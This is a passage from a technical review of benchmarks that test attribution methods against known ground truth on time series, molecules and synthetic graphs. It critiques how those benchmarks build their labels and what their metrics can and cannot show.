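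| Occlusion with values from the data | 0.554 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.482 | 0.027 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Dynamask | not tested | not tested | 0.88 | 0.70 |

FIT is far ahead with the first set of labels and near the bottom with the second, while the AUROC of integrated gradients rises from 0.57 to 0.91. The two papers trained separate networks, but the labels probably explain most of the reversal. Each set of labels suits the method its creators were testing, because FIT identifies the inputs that changed the prediction, whereas Dynamask identifies those the current prediction depends on.

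Both sets also leave out how the network infers the current state, which is not an input, from the variables. In the original task, A averages 1.6 in one state and −0.4 in the other, while B averages 0.5 and −1.5, so both are good clues to the state. An accurate network should therefore use B even when the formula uses only A. The L2X switching task labels the switch as important, but here marking the clues to the switch as important counts as an error. A perfectly faithful attribution might therefore score below 1 by an unknown amount.

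A harder task, Switch-Feature, has three states and three variables. The state changes at 5% of time steps, so Tonekaboni and colleagues' labels mark roughly 1 cell in 60 as important. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.159, over nine times the proportion of important cells, and the next best method had 0.048.

AUR needs careful interpretation because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. It equals the average rescaled score of the important cells. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested a model they wrote by hand, which sums the squares of 130 known cells out of 2,500. Occlusion had a perfect AUP of 1.00 but an AUR of only 0.14, compared with 0.99 and 0.58 for Dynamask. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask found many more of the important cells, but an AUP of 1.00 means that occlusion never ranked an unimportant cell above an important one. If occlusion replaces cells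 with zero, its scores equal the squares themselves, and the average of 130 such squares is only about 0.13 of the largest. Its AUR is then low because its scores match the true sizes of the contributions.

### Planted sequences and recent scores

*TIMING* (2025) describes State as a standard test-bed for time-series explanations. Many recent papers also use tasks from TimeX (Queen et al., 2023), a method that trains a second network to produce the mask. In FreqShapes, the class depends on the shape of a repeated spike and how often it occurs. In SeqComb-MV, it depends on which rising and falling stretches appear, possibly on different variables. In LowVar, the signal is a stretch with unusually low variance. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) uses all three, and its labels are the regions that the generator planted.

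How close the scores are to the ceiling depends on the task and the network. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports these AUPRC values for TimeX:

| Network | FreqShapes | SeqComb-MV |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.990 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional network | 0.749 | 0.702 |

With an LSTM, FreqShapes is effectively solved, because one method already comes within 0.01 of the maximum score. The same method largely fails on SeqComb-MV with an LSTM, though the two tasks are about equally hard with a convolutional network. On Switch-Feature, *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research agents, lists an AUP of 0.902 for occlusion, so even a simple method gets close to the maximum on that measure. Occlusion's AUR is only 0.374, but as the hand-written model shows, a low AUR doesn't necessarily mean that a method missed important cells.

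Other synthetic tasks leave more room for improvement. On two synthetic tasks in *ShapeX* (2025), the paper's own method, which explains predictions through short characteristic segments, has AUPRC values of 0.74 and 0.82 with an LSTM. Integrated gradients comes second with 0.48 and 0.51, ahead of Dynamask, TimeX and its successor TimeX++, all designed for time series. But a method built around segments has an advantage if the labels mark whole segments. Similarly, *TimeX++* (2024) penalises masks with gaps, which helps its method's score whenever the planted signal is continuous, even if the network doesn't use all of it.

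*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) extends planted labels to forecasting. Its benchmark generates series that contain a daily cycle and separate planted causes, and labels only the causes as important. The forecasting model receives its position in the cycle as an extra input, so it doesn't need to read the cycle from the series. If it still did, accurate attributions would look wrong. The generator also follows the structural assumptions of the paper's own method, with a counterpart for each of the method's components, which gives that method an advantage in the comparison.

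## How can the important atoms in a molecule be computed?

Experimenters can use real molecules as inputs and still know the rule that determines the outcome. A program can check whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the same check identifies the atoms that form the ring.

### From a molecule to a labelled graph

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a molecule as a graph with a node for each atom and an edge for each bond. Each node starts with a list of numbers encoding the element, and each edge starts with a list encoding the type of bond. The network then updates the nodes in rounds, combining each atom's numbers with those of its neighbours. After three rounds of this message passing, an atom's numbers can reflect anything up to three bonds away. A final layer combines the numbers from all the atoms into one prediction.

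Substructure search finds every place in a molecule where a small pattern of atoms and bonds fits. Chemists write the patterns in a notation called SMARTS, which can specify elements, bond types, rings and attached hydrogens. The outcome is 1 if the search finds a match and 0 otherwise, and the matching atoms are labelled important. The outcomes contain no measurement error, and nobody has to annotate anything by hand.

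These labels are ground truth about the data, and they depend on exactly how the pattern is written. For example, one widely used pattern for a phenyl group requires five of the six ring carbons to carry a hydrogen. A benzene ring attached to the rest of the molecule in two places doesn't match it, so its atoms are labelled unimportant.

### Sixteen invented binding rules

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) used substructure search to decide which real molecules would bind to imaginary proteins. They wrote 16 rules, such as "fluoride and carbonyl", each using up to four of ten chemical groups, joined by "and", "or" and "no". For a rule with two groups, they drew 1,200 molecules with both groups, 1,200 with neither and 1,200 with each group alone, so that one group would not predict the other.

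They trained two kinds of GNN on each rule and scored the atoms with integrated gradients. This method needs a baseline with a neutral prediction, so two-thirds of each training batch consisted of blank molecules, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. Atoms in a forbidden group should lower the prediction, so the researchers reversed the sign of the scores for these groups. They then computed an AUROC for each molecule and averaged the results.

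| Rule | Graph convolution: prediction | Graph convolution: attribution | Message-passing network: prediction | Message-passing network: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

All the figures are AUROC. The networks predicted almost perfectly, but the attributions matched the labels less well as the rules became more complex.

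McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules where the attribution had highlighted the wrong atoms, to find out whether the errors came from the attributions or the networks. One molecule had the required amine, ether and phenyl, but the attribution also highlighted other ring atoms. They changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The edited molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution score.

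They conclude that the attributions were misplaced because the networks had not learned these rules. They therefore treat the attribution score as a test of the network and its training data, and assume that integrated gradients is faithful. The edits are good evidence that the networks had flaws, but a few successful edits per rule cannot show that these flaws explain the whole gap between 0.60 and 1. Some of the gap may still come from the attribution method.

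The same procedure can test a real dataset. McCloskey and colleagues took molecules collected for the protein ADRB2 and relabelled them using a hypothetical binding rule that requires a benzene ring and a short carbon chain ending in a charged amine. The network's predictions had an AUROC of 1.0, but its attributions had an AUROC of only 0.11, far below chance. Only the charged amine stood out consistently. In one example, a small edit meant the molecule no longer satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

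Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found similar problems in models that receive a list of a molecule's fragments instead of a graph. Adding non-binding molecules with matching fragments to the data reduced the number of important fragments the attributions missed. Most of the wrongly highlighted fragments tend to occur with the important ones.

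### A molecule with two benzene rings

Diphenylmethane consists of two benzene rings joined by one carbon. If the rule is "contains a benzene ring", either ring satisfies it. A network can apply the rule by detecting only one ring, so an attribution to either ring alone, or to both, may be correct.

McCloskey and colleagues handle this by computing AUROC against every valid label and keeping the highest value. The table applies the rule to three attributions:

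| Attribution | Label: ring A | Label: ring B | Label: both rings | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring A high, joining carbon low, ring B zero | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both rings equally high, joining carbon low | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three atoms of each ring high, joining carbon low, the rest zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the only label marked both rings, the first attribution would score no better than chance. If the only label marked ring A, the second attribution would score 0.57, because ring B's atoms would count as errors.

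Taking the best match also raises the AUROC of random scores. I roughly calculate that a random ranking of these 13 atoms has an expected best AUROC of about 0.7. The size of this advantage depends on the molecule, since two rings allow three labels and three rings allow seven. A score of 0.7 may be no better than chance here, so the benchmark needs a random control scored in the same way.

### Which method works with which network?

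Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, turned this approach into a general comparison of attribution methods. They took four tasks from McCloskey and colleagues' data:

- benzene
- fluoride and carbonyl
- unbranched alkane and carbonyl
- amine and ether and benzene

Another task used graded labels. The Crippen model estimates how much more readily a molecule dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water by giving each type of atom a fixed weight and adding up the weights. These weights are the atoms' true contributions to the total, which the networks had to predict for 1,127 molecules. Three further tasks used motifs in artificial graphs.

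The comparison covers four kinds of GNN, which differ in how atoms exchange information. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), an atom receives only its neighbours' numbers. A message-passing neural network (MPNN) also uses the bonds, and Graph Nets add a list of numbers shared by the whole molecule. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

The attribution methods were class activation maps (CAM), two versions of Grad-CAM, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and, for the GAT, attention weights. Random scores served as a control. CAM is especially simple on a graph. If the network's last step is to sum over the atoms, each atom's score is its own term in that sum:

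score of atom j = w · hⱼ

Here, hⱼ is the atom's list of numbers after the last round of message passing and w is the list of output weights. The label marks only atoms, so when a method also scored bonds, the researchers split each bond's score equally between its two atoms.

They tried 195 configurations for each combination of network, method and task, and kept the 10% with the best predictions, all above 95%. For the classification tasks, they scored attributions by AUROC with the best-match rule. For the Crippen task, they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs in the right order.

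CAM and integrated gradients matched the labels best, with statistically significant differences in 90% of pairwise comparisons. Their accuracy also varied least between good configurations, though this difference was significant in only 37.5% of comparisons. GCNs had the most accurate attributions on average, but the difference from other networks was not significant in most comparisons. Attention weights did poorly. Every method gave erratic results on Graph Nets, possibly because the shared list mixes information from different atoms.

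Attribution accuracy also fell late in training, even when the network was not overfitting. So two networks that predict equally well can get different attribution scores because one trained for longer.

#### Damaging the training data

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also tested whether attributions get worse when the network does. In one experiment, they shuffled the outcomes for between 0% and 100% of the training molecules, then computed Kendall's tau between the networks' predictive performance and attribution accuracy. CAM had the highest correlation, with significant differences in 94% of comparisons once Graph Nets were excluded.

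In the second experiment, the outcome was always whether a molecule contained fragment P, but fragment Q was spuriously correlated with it because a growing share of training molecules with P also contained Q. As this share rose, the networks became better at recognising molecules with both fragments and worse at recognising those with P alone. The researchers expected a faithful attribution to highlight both P and Q as this happened, and CAM and integrated gradients did so most consistently on GCNs and MPNNs.

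They call both experiments tests of faithfulness, but both still compare attributions with labels from the data. A network that had switched entirely from P to Q would also recognise molecules with both fragments and fail on those with P alone. A faithful attribution for this network would highlight only Q and score lower for leaving out P.

In a final test, they made small changes to 40 molecules per task that left the labels intact. No method's accuracy changed much on average, and CAM's varied least. Overall, they recommend using CAM with a GCN. If the network has no final sum over atoms, they suggest integrated gradients, with Grad-CAM as the second choice.

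#### What the reviewers objected to

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), two reviewers doubted that results from mostly molecular data would hold for other graphs, such as social networks, which can be far larger. Another questioned whether splitting a bond's score equally between its atoms reflects what each atom contributed.

A reviewer also pointed out that attribution methods are sensitive to their own settings, and the study had varied only the networks' settings. SmoothGrad is a partial exception because the researchers compared different noise levels for it, but they chose the one that best matched the benzene labels, which raises a different concern.

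The same reviewer asked why Kendall's tau was low for every method on the Crippen task. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge that a network might predict the total in some other way. They consider this unlikely given its accuracy, but accuracy is weak evidence here. Suppose two types of atom have weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and always occur in equal numbers. A network that gives each a weight of 0.2 predicts every total perfectly, but a faithful attribution for that network would show the two types as equally important.

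One reviewer missed two things in the submitted version, graph attention networks and GNNExplainer, a method designed for graphs that learns which parts to keep so that the prediction survives. The published version includes the first but not the second. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023) later tested GNNExplainer and seven other methods in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. The table shows some of their accuracy scores, where higher is better:

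| Method | Benzene | Fluoride and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| Plain gradient | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.044 | 0.091 |

SubgraphX, which searches for influential groups of connected atoms, and Grad-CAM do best on benzene but far worse than random on the two-part rule. Integrated gradients, the second choice in the 2020 recommendations, does worse than random on benzene. The two studies used different networks and accuracy measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make a general ranking of methods hard to defend.

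### Toxic fragments in place of benzene rings

Rao, Zheng and Yang (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, a workshop paper that Rao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) followed with a journal article of the same title, object that such tasks are too simple. Dozens of different fragments can make a molecule toxic, for example. They built benchmarks at three levels of difficulty:

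| Level | Dataset | Molecules | Atoms labelled important |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | Three-membered ring | 3,152 | the ring |
| One pattern | Benzene | 12,000 | the ring |
| Many patterns | Mutagenicity | 6,506 | any of 46 known toxic fragments |
| Many patterns | Liver damage | 587 | any of 12 known toxic fragments |
| Similar pairs | hERG, a protein that drugs must avoid blocking | 6,993 | where the two molecules differ |
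| Similar pairs | CYP450, a group of enzymes that break down drugs | 9,122 | where the two molecules differ |

From the second level on, the outcomes are laboratory or clinical findings, so the pattern no longer determines them by definition. A molecule may contain a listed fragment but be toxic for another reason.

The networks were nearly perfect at the first level, and attributions clearly beat random scores. At the second level, attributions for liver damage classified between 84% and 94% of atoms correctly, which Rao and colleagues take as evidence that the networks detected the toxic fragments. But the networks' accuracy on this three-way task was between 38% and 43%, compared with 39% for always guessing the largest class. Networks this inaccurate are very unlikely to have learned which fragments damage the liver. The attribution figure may be high because most atoms are unimportant,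 so a method that highlights very few atoms still classifies most of them correctly.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients did best overall, whereas CAM had done best in 2020. At the third level, F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only 0.10 to 0.29. The networks also predicted poorly at that level, so they had learned little that attributions could reveal.

Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from weak models. Their network reads a molecule as a string of characters. They first trained it to detect chemical groups found by substructure search. The search patterns exclude certain surroundings, so that a carboxylic acid doesn't count as a ketone. The network detected the groups perfectly, and four of the five attribution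 methods gave nearly identical scores. The fifth, Grad-CAM, spread importance to neighbouring atoms.

They then trained it to predict mutagenicity, where its AUROC was 0.85, and flipped up to half of the training outcomes. The methods agreed less as the network got worse, and agreement fell much more sharply once its AUROC reached about 0.65. SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT stayed close together at every noise level, even when half the outcomes were wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The version of SHAP used here averages integrated gradients over noisy baselines, so its agreement with integrated gradients is little evidence that either is right.

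### Similar molecules with very different effects

Rao and colleagues' third level uses activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different potency. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 prediction methods on data for 30 proteins and similar targets. All 24 methods had trouble with such pairs.

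*Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* (Jiménez-Luna et al., 2021) presents a much larger benchmark based on activity cliffs. It covers 723 proteins and uses pairs of molecules that share a large common core but differ at least tenfold in potency. The labels are based on the assumption that the atoms outside the core cause the difference, so these atoms should get positive scores in the more potent molecule and negative scores in the other.

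No substructure rule defines the outcome in this benchmark, so the criticism that finding a known pattern is too easy doesn't apply. However, the labels are less certain. Suppose three molecules share a core and differ in one attached group, and the concentrations needed to block a protein are 10, 100 and 1,000 nanomolar, where a lower concentration means a more potent molecule. The group on the middle molecule is labelled negative when compared with the first molecule and positive when compared with the third, although the molecule and the prediction are the same in both cases. Jiménez-Luna and colleagues recognised this problem and also used a measure that avoids it, called global direction, which checks only whether the differing atoms have a higher average score in the more potent molecule.

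They found that older models, such as random forests, had more accurate attributions than GNNs, but no method worked consistently on new molecules. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* (2026) reports a similar gap on activity cliffs from three classes of antibiotic. The contribution scores of the drugs' cores could explain the loss of activity in 92% of pairs with a random forest and 69% with a GNN. The two models were almost level, at 81% and 79%, on a test for a harmful fragment outside the core.

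*Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) narrowed the gap by changing the GNN's training objective. It kept the 350 proteins with enough pairs and trained the network to predict each pair's difference in potency from the differing atoms alone. Global direction improved for most attribution methods, especially CAM, Grad-CAM and gradient times input, but the average correlation between the network's predictions and measured potency fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84. The new objective also builds in the benchmark's assumption that only the differing atoms matter. If a new group acts by shifting how the shared core sits in the protein, the core matters too, and neither the labels nor the training objective accounts for this.

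### Molecules that lack the pattern

Most of these benchmarks leave out molecules that lack the pattern, where no atom is important and AUROC is undefined. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, score these molecules separately. They return to substructure rules, arguing that a method should first pass a test whose answer is certain, but they use 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks of increasing difficulty. The tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus, any of four halogens, indole (a double ring), any of 480 fragments that cause false alarms in drug screening, more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms.

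When the pattern is absent, an attribution passes if none of its scores is an outlier, meaning that none lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores. When the pattern is present, the measure is AUROC. The table gives averages over the tasks for the network with the best predictions:

| Method | Pattern absent: share passed | Pattern present: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
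| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Gradient methods find patterns well but also highlight atoms when the pattern is absent. PGMExplainer, which models how the prediction depends on the atoms, rarely does this but is less accurate when the pattern is present. Averaging the two columns would hide this difference. An attribution that gives every atom the same score passes every case where the pattern is absent and has an AUROC of 0.5 where it is present. Its average is 0.75, and only three of the 14 methods with atom scores have a higher one.

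The outlier rule can also misjudge attributions. If half of the atoms score 1 and the other half 0, there are no outliers, so the attribution passes even though it highlights half the molecule. If more than three-quarters of the atoms score exactly zero, the interquartile range is zero, so a single tiny nonzero score makes the attribution fail. Uneven scores can also be faithful, for instance if the network uses a benzene ring as partial evidence for an indole before detecting that the rest is missing.

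Proszewska and colleagues did more than most to check what their network had learned. They replaced the labelled atoms with carbon but kept the original outcomes, so a network that relied on those atoms should fail. Its F1 score fell from 99.8% to zero for boron and from 99% to 9% for indole, but only from 94% to 40% for the screening fragments. The network also recognised the simpler patterns almost perfectly in random assemblies of atoms. Limiting the comparison to correct predictions changed the attribution scores by at most 0.06, with one exception.

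They conclude that the attribution methods, not the network, caused the poor scores. This is convincing for single atoms and for indole, but less so for rings, where the methods did worst and the carbon test was not used. Only 5.7% of molecules contain a large ring, so a network that always predicts "no" would have a weighted F1 score of about 92%, and the trained network scored 93%. With both answers weighted equally, the trained network's F1 score was 70%, so it often missed large rings or reported ones that weren't there.

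## Are planted patterns in synthetic graphs a fair test?

With real molecules, an experimenter can choose the rule but cannot design the graphs. Synthetic graphs give control over both. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced four tasks of this kind, along with an attribution method of the same name. In these tasks, the network predicts an outcome for each node rather than for the whole graph.

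### Houses, cycles and grids

| Task | Base graph | Planted motif | Outcome of a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes | 80 houses of five nodes | top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs | houses | the same four roles in either community |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with eight levels | 80 cycles of six nodes | in a cycle or not |
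| Tree-Grid | the same tree | 3-by-3 grids | in a grid or not |

"BA" stands for Barabási-Albert, a way of growing a random graph in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many neighbours. Each motif is attached to a randomly chosen node of the base graph, and BA-Shapes also has extra random edges. Only BA-Community has informative node features, so in the other tasks the neural network has to rely on the graph's structure.

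A house is a square with a triangle on top, which makes five nodes and six edges. BA-Shapes has 700 nodes, 400 of them in houses. An attribution method explains the prediction for a house node by scoring the edges around it, and the ground-truth labels mark the six edges of its house as important.

GNNExplainer assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the messages along the edge by that number. It then adjusts the numbers to minimise

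−log(probability of the original prediction) + penalty × (sum of the numbers)

The first term keeps the edges that support the prediction, and the second pushes the rest towards zero.

Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) lists these AUROC values:

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
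|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| Gradient | 0.882 | 0.905 | 0.667 |

On Tree-Grid, 0.875 is 31% higher than 0.667, so the 43.0% is probably the gain over the other alternative, attention weights, which would then have scored about 0.61. Those weights came from a separately trained attention network, so this comparison reflects differences between networks as well as between methods. Ying and colleagues also matched the size of GNNExplainer's explanations to that of the motif, which a user would not know. They did not compare it with random scores or simple rules.

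### When the network does not use the planted edges

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that a network trained on synthetic graphs may not use the planted edges, so a faithful attribution can score badly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they found.

First, a network can treat one class as the default. Suppose every graph contains either a triangle or a square, and the network must predict which. It can always give "triangle" a score of 1, and give "square" a score of 2 if it detects a square and 0 otherwise. For a graph with a triangle, the scores are 1 and 0, and deleting the triangle doesn't change them, so the labels mark three edges that the network never used.

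The same thing seems to happen with real molecules. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that a network assigns to a chosen class. For a network trained to recognise mutagenic molecules, it generated a graph that the network classified as non-mutagenic with a probability of 1, although the graph had no special pattern. The missing watermarks in the bird photographs caused a similar problem.

Evidence can also be redundant. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the square or the triangle inside a house can be enough for the right prediction. Suppose a network uses only the triangle, and the node's surroundings contain the six house edges and 14 others. A perfectly faithful attribution gives the triangle's three edges a score of 1 and everything else 0. Its AUROC is only 0.75, because the other three house edges tie with the background. An attribution that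 highlights the whole house has an AUROC of 1, although the network didn't use half of the highlighted edges.

#### A ranking that ignores the network

Some simple rules find the motif without using the network. In Tree-Cycles, most of the edges within reach of a three-layer network often belong to the cycle. The table shows this for one cycle attached to an inner node of the tree, with no other cycle nearby. Precision is measured at 6, and the last column gives the precision when edges are ranked by their distance from the explained node.

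| Node to explain | Edges within reach | Cycle edges | Random ranking: precision | Distance ranking: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The node that joins the tree | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| One step from it (two nodes) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two steps from it (two nodes) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Opposite it | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | undefined |

Averaged over the six nodes, a random ranking has a precision of 0.71. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) also found that random scores did surprisingly well at ranking nodes on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and attributed this to the small region that the methods had to search. AUROC corrects for this high baseline, but ranking by distance still does clearly better than chance.

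Personalised PageRank, a more refined rule of this sort, scores each node by how often a random walk visits it when the walk keeps returning to the node being explained. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) found that it did best on the synthetic benchmarks, while gradient methods did better on more complex graphs. PageRank doesn't use the trained network, so its success on the synthetic benchmarks reflects how they were built more than its ability to explain the network's predictions.

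#### Weak networks and unsuitable ones

A poorly trained network may not have found the motif. The networks that researchers explain usually predict well. For example, *PAGE* (2024), a later attribution method, uses one with an accuracy of 94.1% on BA-Shapes and 97.1% on Tree-Cycles. But even a network this accurate may rely on shortcuts. In Tree-Cycles, five of a cycle's six nodes have exactly two neighbours, while most tree nodes have three, or one at the tips. By a rough calculation, counting neighbours alone classifies about 85% of the nodes correctly. A network that learned only this would use the two edges next to the node, but the labels would still mark all six edges of the cycle as important.

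The last pitfall is an architecture that computes the answer differently than the labels assume. Suppose a node's outcome is 1 if it has a red neighbour, and one node has a red neighbour and three white ones. The labels mark only the edge to the red neighbour. If the network averages over the neighbours, it gets 1/4, and deleting the edges to the white neighbours would raise this to 1. All four edges affect the output, so an attribution that highlights the white neighbours' edges is not wrong.

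Networks that only pass messages between neighbours have particular trouble detecting cycles. If the nodes have no distinguishing features, a node on an isolated ring of six receives the same messages as a node on a ring of twelve, so the network cannot detect that the ring closes after six steps. It can still solve Tree-Cycles by using the neighbour counts around a node, because the tree contains no long runs of nodes with two neighbours, but then it is not detecting the closed cycle that the labels describe.

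### Infections, communities and conflicting evidence

Faber and colleagues still use synthetic graphs. They propose three new tasks, named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

In the infection task, the network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the labels mark the path between them. Suppose node v has neighbours a, b and c, and the only infected node, i, is attached to a. The distance is 2, and the important edges are v–a and a–i. Deleting either edge changes the distance, so neither is redundant. Ranking edges by closeness to v fails here, with an AUROC of 0.25, because v–b and v–c are closer to v than a–i is. The task also suits message passing, since the information has to travel along the labelled path.

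Redundancy would return if a node had two equally short infection paths, so *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), which reuses the task, tests only nodes with a unique path. Nodes too far from any infection still form a default class because they have no path to mark.

The community task is to recognise which densely connected group a node belongs to. The saturation task tests negative evidence, meaning edges that count against the prediction. For example, a node's outcome might depend on whether it has more red or blue neighbours. If it has three red neighbours, one blue and two white, the red edges support the prediction "red", the blue edge opposes it and the white edges are irrelevant. Someone who wants to know what could change the prediction needs to see the blue edge.

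GNNExplainer cannot show that an edge opposes the prediction. At best, it turns the edge off, giving it a score of zero, and the size penalty pushes irrelevant edges to zero as well. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* derives this result and checks it on the task. GNNExplainer's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the positive gradients, where 1 means that the two sets of scores are proportional. Signed gradients, which take much less computation, recovered the true labels. This success depends on the network being simple. If red neighbours far outnumber blue ones, the predicted probability may be so close to 1 that its gradients almost vanish, which is the saturation the task is named after.

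The published code uses a single-layer network for this experiment. This network uses information only from a node's direct neighbours, so it has few ways to reach the answer except by counting colours. Whether the labels can be trusted here therefore depends as much on the choice of network as on the choice of graph.

### A house next to every node

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues respond to the critique with a generator called ShapeGGen. It is part of GraphXAI, a library that also contains real datasets, attribution methods and measures. They set out to avoid redundant evidence, weak networks and trivial rules. The standard version works as follows:

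1. Create 1,200 houses and attach extra nodes to each, six on average.
2. Connect some of the resulting clusters, but reject any edge that would put more than two houses in a node's immediate neighbourhood.
3. Give a node outcome 0 if its immediate neighbourhood touches one house and outcome 1 if it touches two.
4. Give each node 11 features, four of which are correlated with its outcome.
5. To explain a node, mark all house nodes within three steps of it as important, along with the edges that connect them to one another or to the explained node. Mark the four informative features too.

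The graph has 13,150 nodes, and two-thirds of them have outcome 1. Other settings change the motif, the number of informative features, and whether connected nodes tend to have similar features (homophily) or different ones (heterophily). The experimenter can also tie the outcome to a protected feature that stands for something like gender.

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight methods against random scores. They selected the highest-scoring 25% of nodes or edges and measured accuracy as intersection over union with the labels. They also measured unfaithfulness, which doesn't use labels. It is 1 − e^(−D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original prediction and the prediction from the selected parts alone, so zero means the prediction didn't change.

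The table shows some of the results. GIN is a graph network in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages. PGExplainer trains a second network to score edges for many cases at once.

| Method | Nodes, GIN: accuracy | Nodes, GIN: unfaithfulness | Nodes, GCN: accuracy | Edges, GIN: accuracy | Edges, GIN: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.383 | 0.271 | 0.548 |
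| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.188 | not tested | not tested |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.165 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.194 | not tested | not tested |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.302 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.419 |

SubgraphX clearly leads on nodes. Its score is also better than it looks, because a selection of 25% of the nodes cannot include all the labeled ones. About 46% of the nodes in the graph belong to houses. If the same holds around the explained node, even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.55.

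The accuracy of random scores should be about the same in both comparisons, because neither the scores nor the labels depend on the network. Yet it is 0.148 in the GIN comparison and 0.075 in the GCN comparison. GNNExplainer has almost the same accuracy in both, so it appears to be worse than chance with GIN and better than chance with GCN. Some unexplained difference in the procedure must have changed the baseline, so conclusions about methods near it are unreliable.

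On edges, SubgraphX matches the labels best but preserves the prediction worst, even worse than random edges. PGExplainer does the reverse. If the network relied on the labelled edges, keeping more of them should help preserve the prediction. Unfaithfulness is also a flawed measure, because a graph with most of its edges removed is unlike the training data, but such a complete reversal suggests that the edge labels do not describe this network well.

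The feature labels look doubtful for a similar reason. Unfaithfulness was between 0.015 and 0.017 whichever features a method kept, and choosing features at random did as well as the other methods. Agarwal and colleagues call the feature explanations highly faithful, but a simpler reading is that the prediction hardly depended on which features remained. The four marked features may therefore have mattered little to the network.

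They also report that explanations were 60% less unfaithful when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was a house, and conclude that current methods fail on larger explanations. But the fixed selection size could produce much of this difference by itself. Triangles make up about 25% of the nodes in their graph, which matches the share the methods may select, while houses make up 46%. Letting the selection grow with the motif would separate the two causes. Their finding that explanations were 56% more faithful on homophilic graphs than on heterophilic ones does not have this problem, because both graphs contain the same number of houses.

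### Does ShapeGGen avoid the pitfalls?

ShapeGGen handles redundant evidence better. A node with outcome 1 touches two houses, and removing either changes the outcome, so a network that counts houses needs both. But as in BA-Shapes, a network may still recognise a house from only part of it. A network could also predict the outcome from the four informative features, although the results above suggest that this one made little use of them.

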